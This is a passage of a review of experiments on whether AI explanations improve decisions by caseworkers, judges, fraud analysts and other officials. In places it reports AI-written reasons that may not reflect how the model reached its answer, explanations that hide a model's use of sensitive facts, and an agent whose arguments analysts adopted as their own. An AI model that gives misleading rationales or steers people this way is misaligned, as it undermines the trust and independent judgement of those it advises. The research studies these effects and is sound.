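*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022; final version 2024) reports an experiment in which the same distinction is central. The researchers asked 600 people recruited online to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same recommendations from an AI system, 8 of them right and 6 wrong. The wrong ones all matched gender stereotypes, as the system labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

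A third of the participants saw only the recommendations. Another third also saw highlighted words relevant to the task, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". For the rest, the system highlighted words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". The highlights came from two real models that used different words but made the same recommendations. Comparing the groups therefore isolates the effect of adding an explanation and shows how much that effect depends on the explanation's content.

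Explanations did not make people's decisions more accurate. Accuracy was 59.5% with the recommendations alone, 56.9% with task-relevant words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and the differences were not significant. But the explanations did change how errors were distributed between women and men. Among participants who saw only recommendations, the share of professors mistaken for teachers was about 19 percentage points higher for women than for men. Highlighting gendered words reduced this gap to 9.7 points, while highlighting task-relevant words widened it.

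The gap could shrink without any gain in accuracy because people who saw gendered words distrusted stereotypical recommendations whether or not they were correct. Of the six women whom the system labelled teachers, three were teachers and three were professors. Someone who relabels two of the six at random as professors will, on average, correct one mistake and make a new one. Their accuracy stays the same, but they mistake fewer women professors for teachers.

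Whether that makes the decisions fairer depends on how fairness is measured. Error rates became more equal, but people were no better at identifying each person's occupation. The benefit also depends on which errors the researchers chose. If five of the six women had been teachers, the same distrust would mostly have caused new mistakes.

The result for task-relevant words is more worrying for public agencies, because explanations of risk scores usually list similarly relevant factors, such as earlier convictions or months of unemployment, and leave out race. People who saw relevant-looking words corrected fewer of the system's mistakes about men and wrongly overrode more of its correct recommendations about women. An explanation that lists relevant-looking factors might similarly reassure a judge about a score that is wrong more often for one group. Judging biographies is very different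 from deciding bail, though, and nobody has shown this effect with officials.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, the small 2026 experiment on parole decisions, reports a more favourable result. Telling people directly about a model's fairness may work better than leaving them to infer it from a list of factors, but this needs to be tested in a larger study with people who make such decisions for a living.

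### Fairer outcomes and greater perceived fairness

Much of the research linking explanations to fairness has measured only whether people think a system is fair. Schoeffer and colleagues also measured outcomes, and found that the explanation people thought fairer led to the larger gender gap. Participants rated the system's fairness at 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5 when it highlighted task-relevant words and 2.54 when it highlighted gendered ones, although the recommendations were identical.

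Perceptions of fairness affected how often participants overrode the system. Those who thought it least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who thought it fairest. But they overrode more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones, so their low opinion of the system didn't help them find its mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that this makes people easy to mislead. Developers can build explanations that hide a model's use of sensitive facts, and officials who see them may then override the model less.

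The style of an explanation also affects how fair people think a model is. *Explaining Models* (2019) compared four styles and found that people judged a model least fair when the explanation pointed to similar past cases. Participants also disagreed about whether it is fair to base decisions on identical cases at all. Schmude and colleagues interviewed 30 people about the Austrian employment algorithm and found that they could discuss its fairness after an explanation, though the level of detail depended on how well they had understood it. The researchers deliberately did not judge whether the algorithm was fair.

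Perceived fairness has some value of its own, since people who think the state treats them unjustly may lose trust in it. But if staff at a court or employment service say in a survey that the system is fairer since explanations were added, their answers don't show whether its decisions have changed.

The field experiments in Colorado, Fribourg, Dane County and Portugal don't show whether explanations make decisions fairer, because none of them measured how explanations affect differences between groups. The Colorado score may have narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children, but it came without an explanation. Only the Portuguese trial tested explanations, and its researchers did not report whether the effects differed between men and women or between natives and immigrants. Researchers might still be able to use the data to compare men and women within each job centre,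 since both register at the same centres.

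## What happens when the advice is text from a language model?

A separate method such as SHAP usually generates the explanation for a risk score. A language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to write more text, can give an official both an answer and the reasons for it in one fluent paragraph.

SHAP's figures are tied to what the model did because they must add up to its score. A language model's reasons have no comparable link to its answer. The model writes one small piece of text at a time, each based on the text before it, so if the answer comes first, the reasons may just be text that plausibly follows it. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a news report on research into written explanations, notes that these explanations can sound like reasoning without reflecting the process that produced the recommendation.

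How much this matters depends on the task. Suppose a chatbot tells a caseworker that a client must report a cash gift because the benefit rules count gifts as income. The caseworker can look up the rule, and if it does count gifts as income, the advice is good however the chatbot produced it. But if a language model estimated Marta's risk of long-term unemployment and wrote that her age was the main reason, her counsellor would have no rule to look up. The counsellor would need to know whether Marta's age really was the main reason for the estimate, and couldn't learn that from the text alone.

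### Food-stamp questions in Los Angeles

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested advice about rules with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. Government eligibility workers decide the applications, but the caseworkers' mistakes can still mislead a family about what it can claim.

The researchers first built a benchmark of 770 multiple-choice questions about California's food-stamp rules. They chose topics from federal data on common errors in food-stamp cases, used the language model GPT-4 to draft questions, and had professional food-stamp case auditors revise them. Two auditors confirmed each answer. One question asks whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status. The rules determine the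 correct answers, so the researchers could mark every response immediately, whereas studies of bail or unemployment must wait to see what happens to people.

Between May and July 2025, each caseworker took a 45-question test drawn from the benchmark, with instructions not to look anything up. Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, got no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance with GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, so they could control how many were wrong. The chatbots' accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

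| Chatbot | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of suggestions | Average accuracy of caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% |
| Low accuracy (53–73%) | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| Medium accuracy (80–93%) | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| High accuracy (96–100%) | 51 | 98% | 76% |

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points on questions that the researchers had deliberately made difficult. Caseworkers would have scored 20 to 25% by guessing.

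Caseworkers started to fall behind the chatbot once it was right about 80% of the time, and the gap became pronounced above 90%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Even with a perfect chatbot, caseworkers got only 65% of the hardest questions right. The gap is clear, but it's less certain that caseworkers' accuracy levels off. From the medium to the high group, the suggestions improved by 11 points and the caseworkers improved by 3, give or take about 7. That range includes the gain of about 8 points they would have made at their earlier rate of improvement.

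Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. The researchers had plausible wrong suggestions for 35 questions, which unaided caseworkers answered correctly 38% of the time. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, while a wrong one lowered it by 18 points, to about the level of guessing. On easy questions, where unaided caseworkers were right 75% of the time, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

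A chatbot therefore has to be much more accurate to be worth showing on easy questions than on hard ones. On easy questions, a correct suggestion added about 10 points and a wrong one took away 45 to 50, so the chatbot would have to be right more than four times in five to do more good than harm. On hard questions, a correct suggestion added 45 points and a wrong one took away about 9, so even a chatbot that was right one time in five would help slightly. The estimate for easy questions is rough because it is based on only four questions.

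Caseworkers could not tell how accurate their chatbot was. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with its actual accuracy. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions on average, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. They seem to have benefited mainly because the suggestions were usually better than their own answers, which falls short of appropriate reliance. Gosciak and colleagues think caseworkers did not use many of the correct suggestions because they lacked trust in the chatbot, but they did not test this. Inattention may also have contributed, since 37% of participants failed an attention check.

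The suggestions contained some reasons, because the researchers had prompted the models for a rationale followed by an answer. Some texts only restated the question and answer, while others added new information. But no group saw the answers alone, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of adding an explanation. A bare "yes, the client can deduct this" might have helped just as much. The researchers and auditors also picked the most helpful correct text and the most plausible wrong text for each question, so the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of wrong ones may both be larger than with a chatbot's ordinary output.

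None of the suggestions quoted the rules. The real chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, does quote them, and it answered 85% of the study's questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues are now exploring whether citations make caseworkers more accurate. A quoted rule gives caseworkers a reason they can check if they have time.

### Follow-up questions for unemployment claims in Colorado

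The participants in a second trial were officials. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by Stanford researchers, the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department. Colorado's adjudicators decide whether people who have left or lost a job qualify for unemployment benefits. When the worker and the employer give different accounts, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions, which can take weeks.

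The researchers built a tool to help write these questions. One language model reads the claim and suggests topics to ask about, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator selects topics and can add instructions, a second model drafts the questions, and the adjudicator edits them. Because the claims data had to stay on the agency's own systems, the researchers used LLaMA-3 8B, a small model that could run there. They trained it on 46,000 examples based on experienced adjudicators' questions. The tool does not recommend a decision or give reasons for one, so the trial tested help with drafting rather than explanations.

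Eight adjudicators wrote questions for past claims, using the tool in alternate weeks, and produced 788 drafts. To measure quality, the researchers asked six people from the agency's quality-assurance team and senior management to compare pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing whether the tool had been used. The reviewers chose which draft would be better to send and said how strongly they preferred it. This method relies on the agency's own idea of good work, so researchers don't have to define it, but it doesn't measure whether better questions lead to more correct decisions about benefits.

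Reviewers had no significant preference between drafts written with and without the tool (p = 0.37). The tool saved an average of 4 seconds per claim, which could easily be chance, and adjudicators who used it asked slightly more questions, 4.3 instead of 3.8. Yet all eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and half believed it saved time. One possible reason for the lack of a measured effect is that adjudicators could learn a useful topic from the tool one week and ask about it without the tool the next.

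A comparison with old files would have made the tool look much better. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the agency's original questions in 54% of comparisons, and the original questions in 31%. But they also preferred the questions that the trial's eight adjudicators wrote without the tool to the original ones, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, had more time than usual, or taken more care because they were in a trial.

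Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find new topics, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Without the tool, they had done worse than their colleagues. Magesh et al. therefore suggest that it may make work more consistent between adjudicators, which matters because the handling of a claim shouldn't depend on who gets it. But this result covers only two people, and the researchers grouped adjudicators by opinions they gave after using the tool.

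The adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it 1% of the time. Reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones. Magesh and colleagues conclude there is no evidence of over-reliance or under-reliance. But an adjudicator can improve the wording of every question and still miss a topic that the draft left out.

### A model compared with judges

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that judges already use general-purpose language models, but its own study compares a model with judges and does not observe any judge using one. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the conviction. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, which was legally irrelevant,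 whereas the judges tended to discount precedent and favour the sympathetic defendant.

This comparison suggests how a model might decide a case alone, but gives little evidence of what a judge would do with its advice. A judge who felt sorry for the defendant might read a draft from GPT-4o and follow precedent more closely, or might dismiss the draft as too mechanical. To find out, researchers would have to give the draft to some judges, chosen at random, and not to others. It's also debatable which result would be better. Posner and Saran point out that law students decided the case much as GPT-4o did, and few people would want students to replace judges.

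### Do written reasons improve decisions?

The best evidence comes from an experiment outside government, run by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 proposals for new ventures. According to the HBS AI Institute, the proposals were entries to a 2024 health competition run by MIT Solve, and the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners. One group worked alone, another saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Comparing the last two groups shows the effect of adding the rationale.

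In the 2025 version of the paper, both groups given recommendations made better decisions than people working alone, and adding rationales brought no further improvement. Wright reports that in the 2026 version, only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. In that version, rationales made people more likely to follow the model, especially when it recommended rejection, so they turned down more good proposals.

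Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post on the 2026 version, adds that evaluators agreed with about 75% of the model's recommendations whether or not they saw a rationale, while the decisions of people working alone matched the model's 54% of the time. If overall agreement was that similar, the rationales must mainly have changed which recommendations people followed. The rationales also led evaluators to let through fewer weak proposals, so an organisation that worries more about weak proposals than about missing good ones might still want them.

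Both versions found that written reasons did not improve decisions, but they differ on whether the reasons cancelled out the benefit of the recommendation. In both, a "good" proposal means one that a panel of four experts would have advanced, and nobody knows which ventures would have succeeded. The result may not carry over to benefits offices, where the law sets the criteria and a rejected applicant can appeal. If it did, persuasive reasons for refusal would lead caseworkers to deny benefits to eligible people.

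Other recent experiments also found that reasons are persuasive. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 752 people. Showing them a model's reasoning, whether brief or long, made them trust its recommendations more and agree with them more. It also made them use less of their own knowledge that the model lacked. Officials often have such knowledge, for instance from interviewing the client.

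An experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues provides weaker evidence against fluent explanations than it first appeared to. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes how people in the experiment caught 16.2% of a model's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. In an August 2026 revision, however, the researchers reported that the differences between the four kinds of support they tested were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). They also removed the word "persuasion" and concluded that no single kind of support works best everywhere.

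People may also adopt a model's reasons as their own. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 data analysts worked with an AI agent. At each of several steps, the agent argued for one of two defensible choices, selected by coin flip. The analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Every analyst got the arguments, so the trial doesn't show how many would have followed a suggestion without them. If officials behaved the same way, someone appealing against a decision could receive a letter that presented the model's reasons as the official's own, much like the letters that Swedish caseworkers sign.

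## Why do laboratory results often fail to hold in real agencies and courts?

The closest thing to a direct test comes from outside government. In two experiments, the same three professional fraud analysts did the same task with the same model and the same kinds of explanation. The first seemed to show that explanations made the analysts more accurate, but the second, which was much more like their everyday work, found no gain.

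### One fraud task, two experiments

An online retailer scores each card payment for its risk of fraud. Its system approves low-risk payments and declines high-risk ones, and analysts review those in between, where the model is least certain. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had the analysts judge past payments in three stages. The analysts first saw only the payment details, then the details with the score, and finally the score with a feature attribution that listed six facts. The researchers compared attributions from SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

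Half of the payments in this experiment were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The analysts classified 62% of payments correctly with the details alone, 51% with the score, and 57 to 60% with the score and an explanation. The explanations seemed to recover at least half of the accuracy the analysts lost when they saw the score.

But this improvement was not statistically significant. SHAP produced the largest gain, 8.7 points over the score alone, with a margin of error of about 9. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain as significant, which overstates what Jesus and colleagues found.

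In their own 2022 experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues used new payments with the true fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate doubtful cases, and measured the revenue lost to wrong decisions. Each row of the table covers 500 payments.

| What analysts saw | Correct decisions | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
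| Score and SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Score and random explanation | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Score and irrelevant explanation | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

The score made analysts faster and more accurate, though it did not significantly reduce the revenue lost. Explanations improved neither accuracy nor revenue, and they slowed analysts down. The times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated payment, but explanations added roughly 4 to 11 seconds even without it. Analysts also felt more confident with a real explanation, saying they were sure of 27 to 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone.

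Accuracy is a poor measure here, because someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time and beat the analysts in every row. The researchers estimated that letting through a fraudulent payment of $100 costs the retailer $300, while blocking a genuine one costs $80 in present and future sales. If all payments were the same size, approving everything would lose about 13% of the possible revenue. The analysts were doing useful work by that measure, although their accuracy does not show it.

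### What the placebo explanations showed

The last two rows of the table are placebos, which look like explanations but don't show why the model gave the score. The random placebo listed facts picked at random from the model's inputs, so it looked plausible. The irrelevant placebo listed true but useless facts, such as the last digit of the card number or whether the address contained "ave". Both marked each fact at random as raising or lowering the risk. Without placebos, researchers can't tell whether an explanation helps because of its content or because people decide more carefully when they have more to read.

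Analysts decided about as well with placebo explanations as with real ones. They noticed the difference, since they were less confident with placebos and rated the quality of the information much lower, but they did not escalate more payments or lose noticeably more revenue.

The order of the stages makes the comparison less reliable. The analysts saw SHAP explanations first and placebos last, so by the time the placebos appeared, the analysts may have learned to ignore that part of the screen.

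### How strong is the contrast?

Three analysts are too few for either experiment to show how analysts in general respond. The same people took part in both, so differences between people don't explain the contrast, but the analysts had more practice by the second experiment. The researchers also changed several things at once, so nobody knows which change mattered.

The two experiments' results for explanations also differ less than they appear to. Averaged over the three methods, the gain over the score alone was about 7 points (±8) in the first experiment and roughly zero (±4) in the second. If the payments are treated as independent, a difference this large between the experiments would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

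The effect of the score itself changed much more clearly. It lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by almost 6 in the second, and chance alone would rarely produce a reversal that large (p ≈ 0.003). The two experiments are therefore good evidence that an artificial task can mislead researchers about how professionals use a model, but weaker evidence that explanations had a real benefit which then disappeared.

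### Predicting the model is a different task

Many laboratory studies use a proxy task, in which people look at an explanation and predict what the model will output, or ask people which explanation they prefer. Neither method measures decisions. Officials see the model's score on the screen, so they never have to predict it.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether such tasks and measures predict how well people decide. Participants recruited online saw 24 photographs of meals, with advice from a simulated AI system on whether the fat content was above a certain level. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients that the system had recognised. For the proxy task, 183 people predicted the system's answer, while 102 others did the real task of judging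 the fat content themselves.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the system's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: share who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: share who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

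The proxy task showed no difference in performance between explanations that showed similar meals and those that listed ingredients. In the real task, people caught the system's mistakes more often with similar meals, but most preferred the ingredient list. A researcher using only proxy performance or people's preferences would have missed the advantage of similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

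Explanations helped overall in the real task. People working alone were right 46% of the time, compared with 68% with advice and 74% with advice and an explanation. But only 19 people saw advice without an explanation, and the analysis treated their several hundred answers as independent, so the 6-point gain is less certain than a p-value of 0.02 would normally indicate.

In a small follow-up, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them study the explanations more closely than usual. The same effect could distort interviews with officials. The judges who misread counterfactuals were also thinking aloud, so judges in a busy court might pay even less attention to explanations.

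This also limits what we can conclude from officials' preferences. Child-welfare screeners in Colorado found a list of factor contributions helpful in nearly every case, but their approval is weak evidence that the list would improve their decisions.

### Differences between the laboratory and the office

The most often mentioned difference between laboratory participants and officials is expertise. Officials know the work and have opinions about it, whereas someone recruited online to judge a stranger's risk of reoffending has little knowledge with which to question the model's prediction. In the *Sibyl* tests, people without screening experience said they relied on the model far more than screeners did. Prior beliefs can also change the effect of an explanation, as may have happened when Portuguese counsellors saw a university degree listed as a risk factor.

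But expertise does not seem to consistently affect performance. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that participant type had no significant effect on how much people gained from working with AI. Experts and laypeople may still respond differently to an explanation in a particular task, and these differences can cancel out in an average.

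A result can reverse when the base rate (how common the outcome is) changes, even if people behave the same way. For example, an explanation might make fraud analysts more suspicious, so that they catch 10 more of every 100 fraudulent payments but also block 4 more of every 100 genuine ones. The net effect depends on the share of payments that are fraudulent.

| Fraud rate | Extra frauds caught | Extra genuine payments blocked | Change in correct decisions |
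|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 20 | +30 |
| 15% | 15 | 34 | −19 |

A study with a balanced sample would report that the explanation improved accuracy, and the company would then see accuracy fall.

The costs of errors can reverse the result again. When payments are $100, a missed fraud costs $300 and a blocked customer costs $80, the 15 extra frauds caught save $4,500 and the 34 blocked customers cost $2,720. The explanation in the second row therefore saves the retailer $1,780, even though it makes decisions less accurate. Similarly, a laboratory study that scores every mistake equally can overstate or understate how much an explanation would help an agency where one kind of error, such as leaving a child in danger, is much worse than another.

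Base rates may also affect what people expect. When Jesus and colleagues showed analysts the score, the analysts treated about 77% of payments as genuine, although only half were. They may have expected fraud to be less common, as it is at work. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that this expectation lowered the analysts' accuracy in the first experiment, but neither experiment tested this directly.

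Officials often have information that the model lacks, while laboratory participants usually have only the facts on the screen. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that show why this could matter. Participants got advice that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with advice, so they would have done better if they had always followed the advice. When they classified photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice, which was better than either they or the system did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore advice.

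By the same logic, a child-welfare team that has just heard the allegation might make better use of a mediocre score than a layperson could. We can only guess whether an explanation would help the team combine the score with what they know or distract them from what they know.

Time pressure is easier to connect with evidence, because explanations take time to read. With SHAP explanations, the fraud analysts' average review time rose from 51 to 67 seconds per payment, so they would review about 53 payments an hour instead of 70. A laboratory participant paid for a fixed session can read everything without falling behind. An official with a queue of clients may skip the explanation or spend less time on the file, and nobody seems to have compared these two responses among real caseworkers.

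Accountability is the factor with the least evidence. A judge may have to defend a release decision in the newspapers, and a caseworker may have to answer to a supervisor for hers, while a participant in an online experiment usually risks losing a small bonus at most. Accountability could make officials read explanations more critically, or it could make them treat explanations as ready-made justifications for following the score. No experiment discussed here varied accountability and explanations together, so both possibilities are guesses.

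Feedback might help officials learn which explanations to trust. The fraud analysts told the researchers that at work they regularly hear how well they are doing and see examples of payments they got wrong. They got neither kind of feedback in the experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues accept that analysts might have made better use of explanations with time and feedback. If so, the experiment underestimated the benefit of explanations for fraud analysts, but perhaps not for officials, whose feedback comes late or not at all.

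Repeated use could change the effect of explanations even without feedback. Participants in the first two experiments by Buçinca and colleagues spent about 7 to 10 minutes with the system, while officials may use the same screen for years. Some would probably stop reading a list that keeps showing the same factors. The fraud analysts spent the most time per payment with SHAP, the first explanation they saw. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the analysts may have become better at ignoring explanations, but the type of explanation changed along with the order, so this is only weak evidence.

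### When explanations did help experts

Explanations can still help people with realistic tasks. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran two preregistered experiments in which all the experts saw a model's score and a random half also saw an explanation in the form of a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the score.

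In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards for defects. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy in the table averages the share of defective items that people judged correctly and the share of faultless items that they judged correctly.

| | Workers, score | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
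|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

These large gains are the added effect of the explanation. Neither group took longer with heatmaps. Among the factory workers with heatmaps, 73% did better than the model alone, so the explanations did more than persuade people to copy the model's answers.

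One likely reason is that a worker could check the explanation against the image. If the heatmap marked a corner of a circuit board, the worker could compare that corner with a photograph of a faultless board and see whether a component was missing. A factor list for a risk score rarely allows such a check. Marta's counsellor can confirm that she is 54, but nothing in the file shows whether being 54 will keep her out of work.

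The results for radiologists fit this account fairly well. A marked area on an X-ray shows where to look, but deciding whether it contains a lesion still takes difficult judgement. Radiologists with heatmaps accepted more of the model's predictions, whether right or wrong, which suggests that they became more willing to agree with the model in general. They were more accurate mainly because they reported fewer lesions that weren't there.

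However, both experiments provide little evidence on catching errors. The model's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong about only 5 of the 200 boards and 5 of the 50 X-rays.

Senoner and colleagues also gave the factory task to laypeople recruited online, who gained 6.3 points from heatmaps, compared with 7.7 for the workers. We would expect similar gains if the benefit came from checking the marked spot, since comparing two photographs takes little expertise. The result also counts against the idea that laboratory findings fail to hold mainly because the participants are laypeople.

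However, the researchers did not vary how easy the explanations were to check. A heatmap also shows where the suspected defect is, which the score does not, so it may simply save people from searching the whole image. The fraud analysts similarly suggested using the explanations to highlight the important parts of the payment record, instead of adding another panel to read.

Image tasks also make improvements easier to detect, because each photograph has a right answer. If an explanation leads workers to correct 5 wrong labels out of 100, accuracy rises by 5 points. Suppose instead that an explanation leads counsellors to move 5 of 100 clients from "low risk" to "high risk", and that each of these clients has a 60% risk of long-term unemployment. All 5 changes are sensible, but on average only 3 clients will stay unemployed and 2 will find work. The counsellors gain 3 correct predictions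 and lose 2, so accuracy rises by 1 point. A field experiment would need tens of thousands of cases to detect a change that small.

Some image studies find smaller gains. Senoner and colleagues cite a 2023 diagnosis study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. They suggest that participants in that study trusted explanations less because they also saw deliberately biased models.

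Officials can sometimes check an explanation, such as one that relies on an entry in a client's record that may be wrong, or one that quotes a benefit rule. The factory result may be most likely to hold in these cases, but nobody has yet tested this with officials.

### What the meta-analyses compare

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people with AI advice did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either figure. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI systems divide the work.

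That advice goes further than the evidence supports. The analysis compares experiments that used explanations with experiments that didn't, but the two groups also differed in their tasks, participants and models. Explanations might help with some tasks and do harm with others, and the researchers say they had too few studies to detect this.

According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that explanations based on features or rules often do not improve decisions beyond what predictions alone achieve. The 2026 paper reports the same for explanations written by a language model. People who saw these explanations followed the system's predictions more often, both right and wrong, so their decisions were no more accurate on average.

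The newest analysis seems to show the opposite. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People did 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than alone, and the gain was larger in experiments where the system gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

This doesn't show that explanations caused the larger gain, because the comparison is again between different experiments, and its baseline is people working alone rather than people who saw the same answer without an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and they call the results exploratory. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the analysis includes almost no systems like the risk scores used in courts and employment services.

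The same study also found that crowdworkers, people paid small sums for online tasks, gained less from AI than other participants did. Laboratory studies that recruit them may therefore underestimate how much AI advice helps professionals. The 2024 analysis found no such difference, and neither result is specifically about explanations.

### Do laboratory and field results really disagree?

Many laboratory experiments also find no benefit from explanations, so laboratory and field results mostly agree on whether explaining a risk score makes people more accurate. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared decisions made with no AI, with predictions alone, and with predictions plus explanations. Predictions tended to help, but adding explanations made no particular difference. Ibrahim and colleagues found much the same for pretrial risk, as did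 Zejnilović and colleagues in the Portuguese field experiment.

This agreement makes the null result more credible, because the two kinds of study have different weaknesses. In a laboratory study, researchers can assign hundreds of people individually and know the right answers, but the task is artificial. The Portuguese experiment had real clients but only six job centres.

Laypeople and counsellors may respond to an explanation in the same way for different reasons. A layperson might ignore a list of factors because she doesn't know how to interpret it, and a counsellor might ignore it because she already knew everything on it. Training could help the layperson but would do little for the counsellor.

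*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists several laboratory studies in which explanations made people more accurate. But it groups studies that compared explanations with predictions alone together with studies that compared them with no assistance, and the second kind can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction. The paper also describes conflicting results about which kinds of explanation work, and finds too little evidence on tabular data, the rows of facts about a person that most risk scores use.

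To show that a benefit fails to carry over, researchers would first have to find it in the laboratory by comparing a score with and without an explanation, then test the same explanation on officials' real cases. Nobody appears to have done this for a public agency. The fraud experiments come closest, but the gain in the first was not significant and the second still used past payments.

The clearer problem is what laboratory studies measure. People's preferences, their confidence and their ability to predict a model's output have turned out to be poor guides to how well they decide. A study that reports only these measures can be accurate and still mislead an agency that wants better decisions.

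### The field evidence is weak too

Realistic studies have involved very few professionals. Three analysts took part in the fraud experiments and eight judges in the study of counterfactuals. The Dane County trial may have tested one official for much of its duration. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the ideal experiment would have enough users to randomise by user instead of by payment.

Results from so few people do not rule out a modest benefit. The second fraud experiment could have missed a gain of 3 percentage points, even when the three explanation methods are combined. In a court that decides thousands of cases a year, a gain of that size would matter to many defendants. A small study of professionals that fails to reproduce a promising laboratory result does not refute it.

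Each field experiment also took place in a single agency or court. Local rules, managers and labour markets affected the results, and agencies that agree to an experiment may be unusually open to criticism or proud of their software. Other agencies therefore can't assume that their staff would respond like the staff in these experiments, or like people recruited online.

Finally, the systems studied are old. The fraud experiments used payments from autumn 2019, and the Portuguese trial ended in June 2020. Better models could change what explanations are useful for. If a model is only slightly better than the official using it, an explanation has to help her spot its mistakes. If the model is much better, she may do best to follow it almost always, and an explanation that gives her reasons to object could do harm.

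It is unclear how quickly findings about people and AI go out of date. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that, in the studies from 2022 and 2023 in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did no worse overall than the better of the two alone. But the 2026 analysis found a loss of 0.35 standard deviations with generative AI, slightly larger than the 2024 average across all studies, so the earlier result may not have been a sign of progress.
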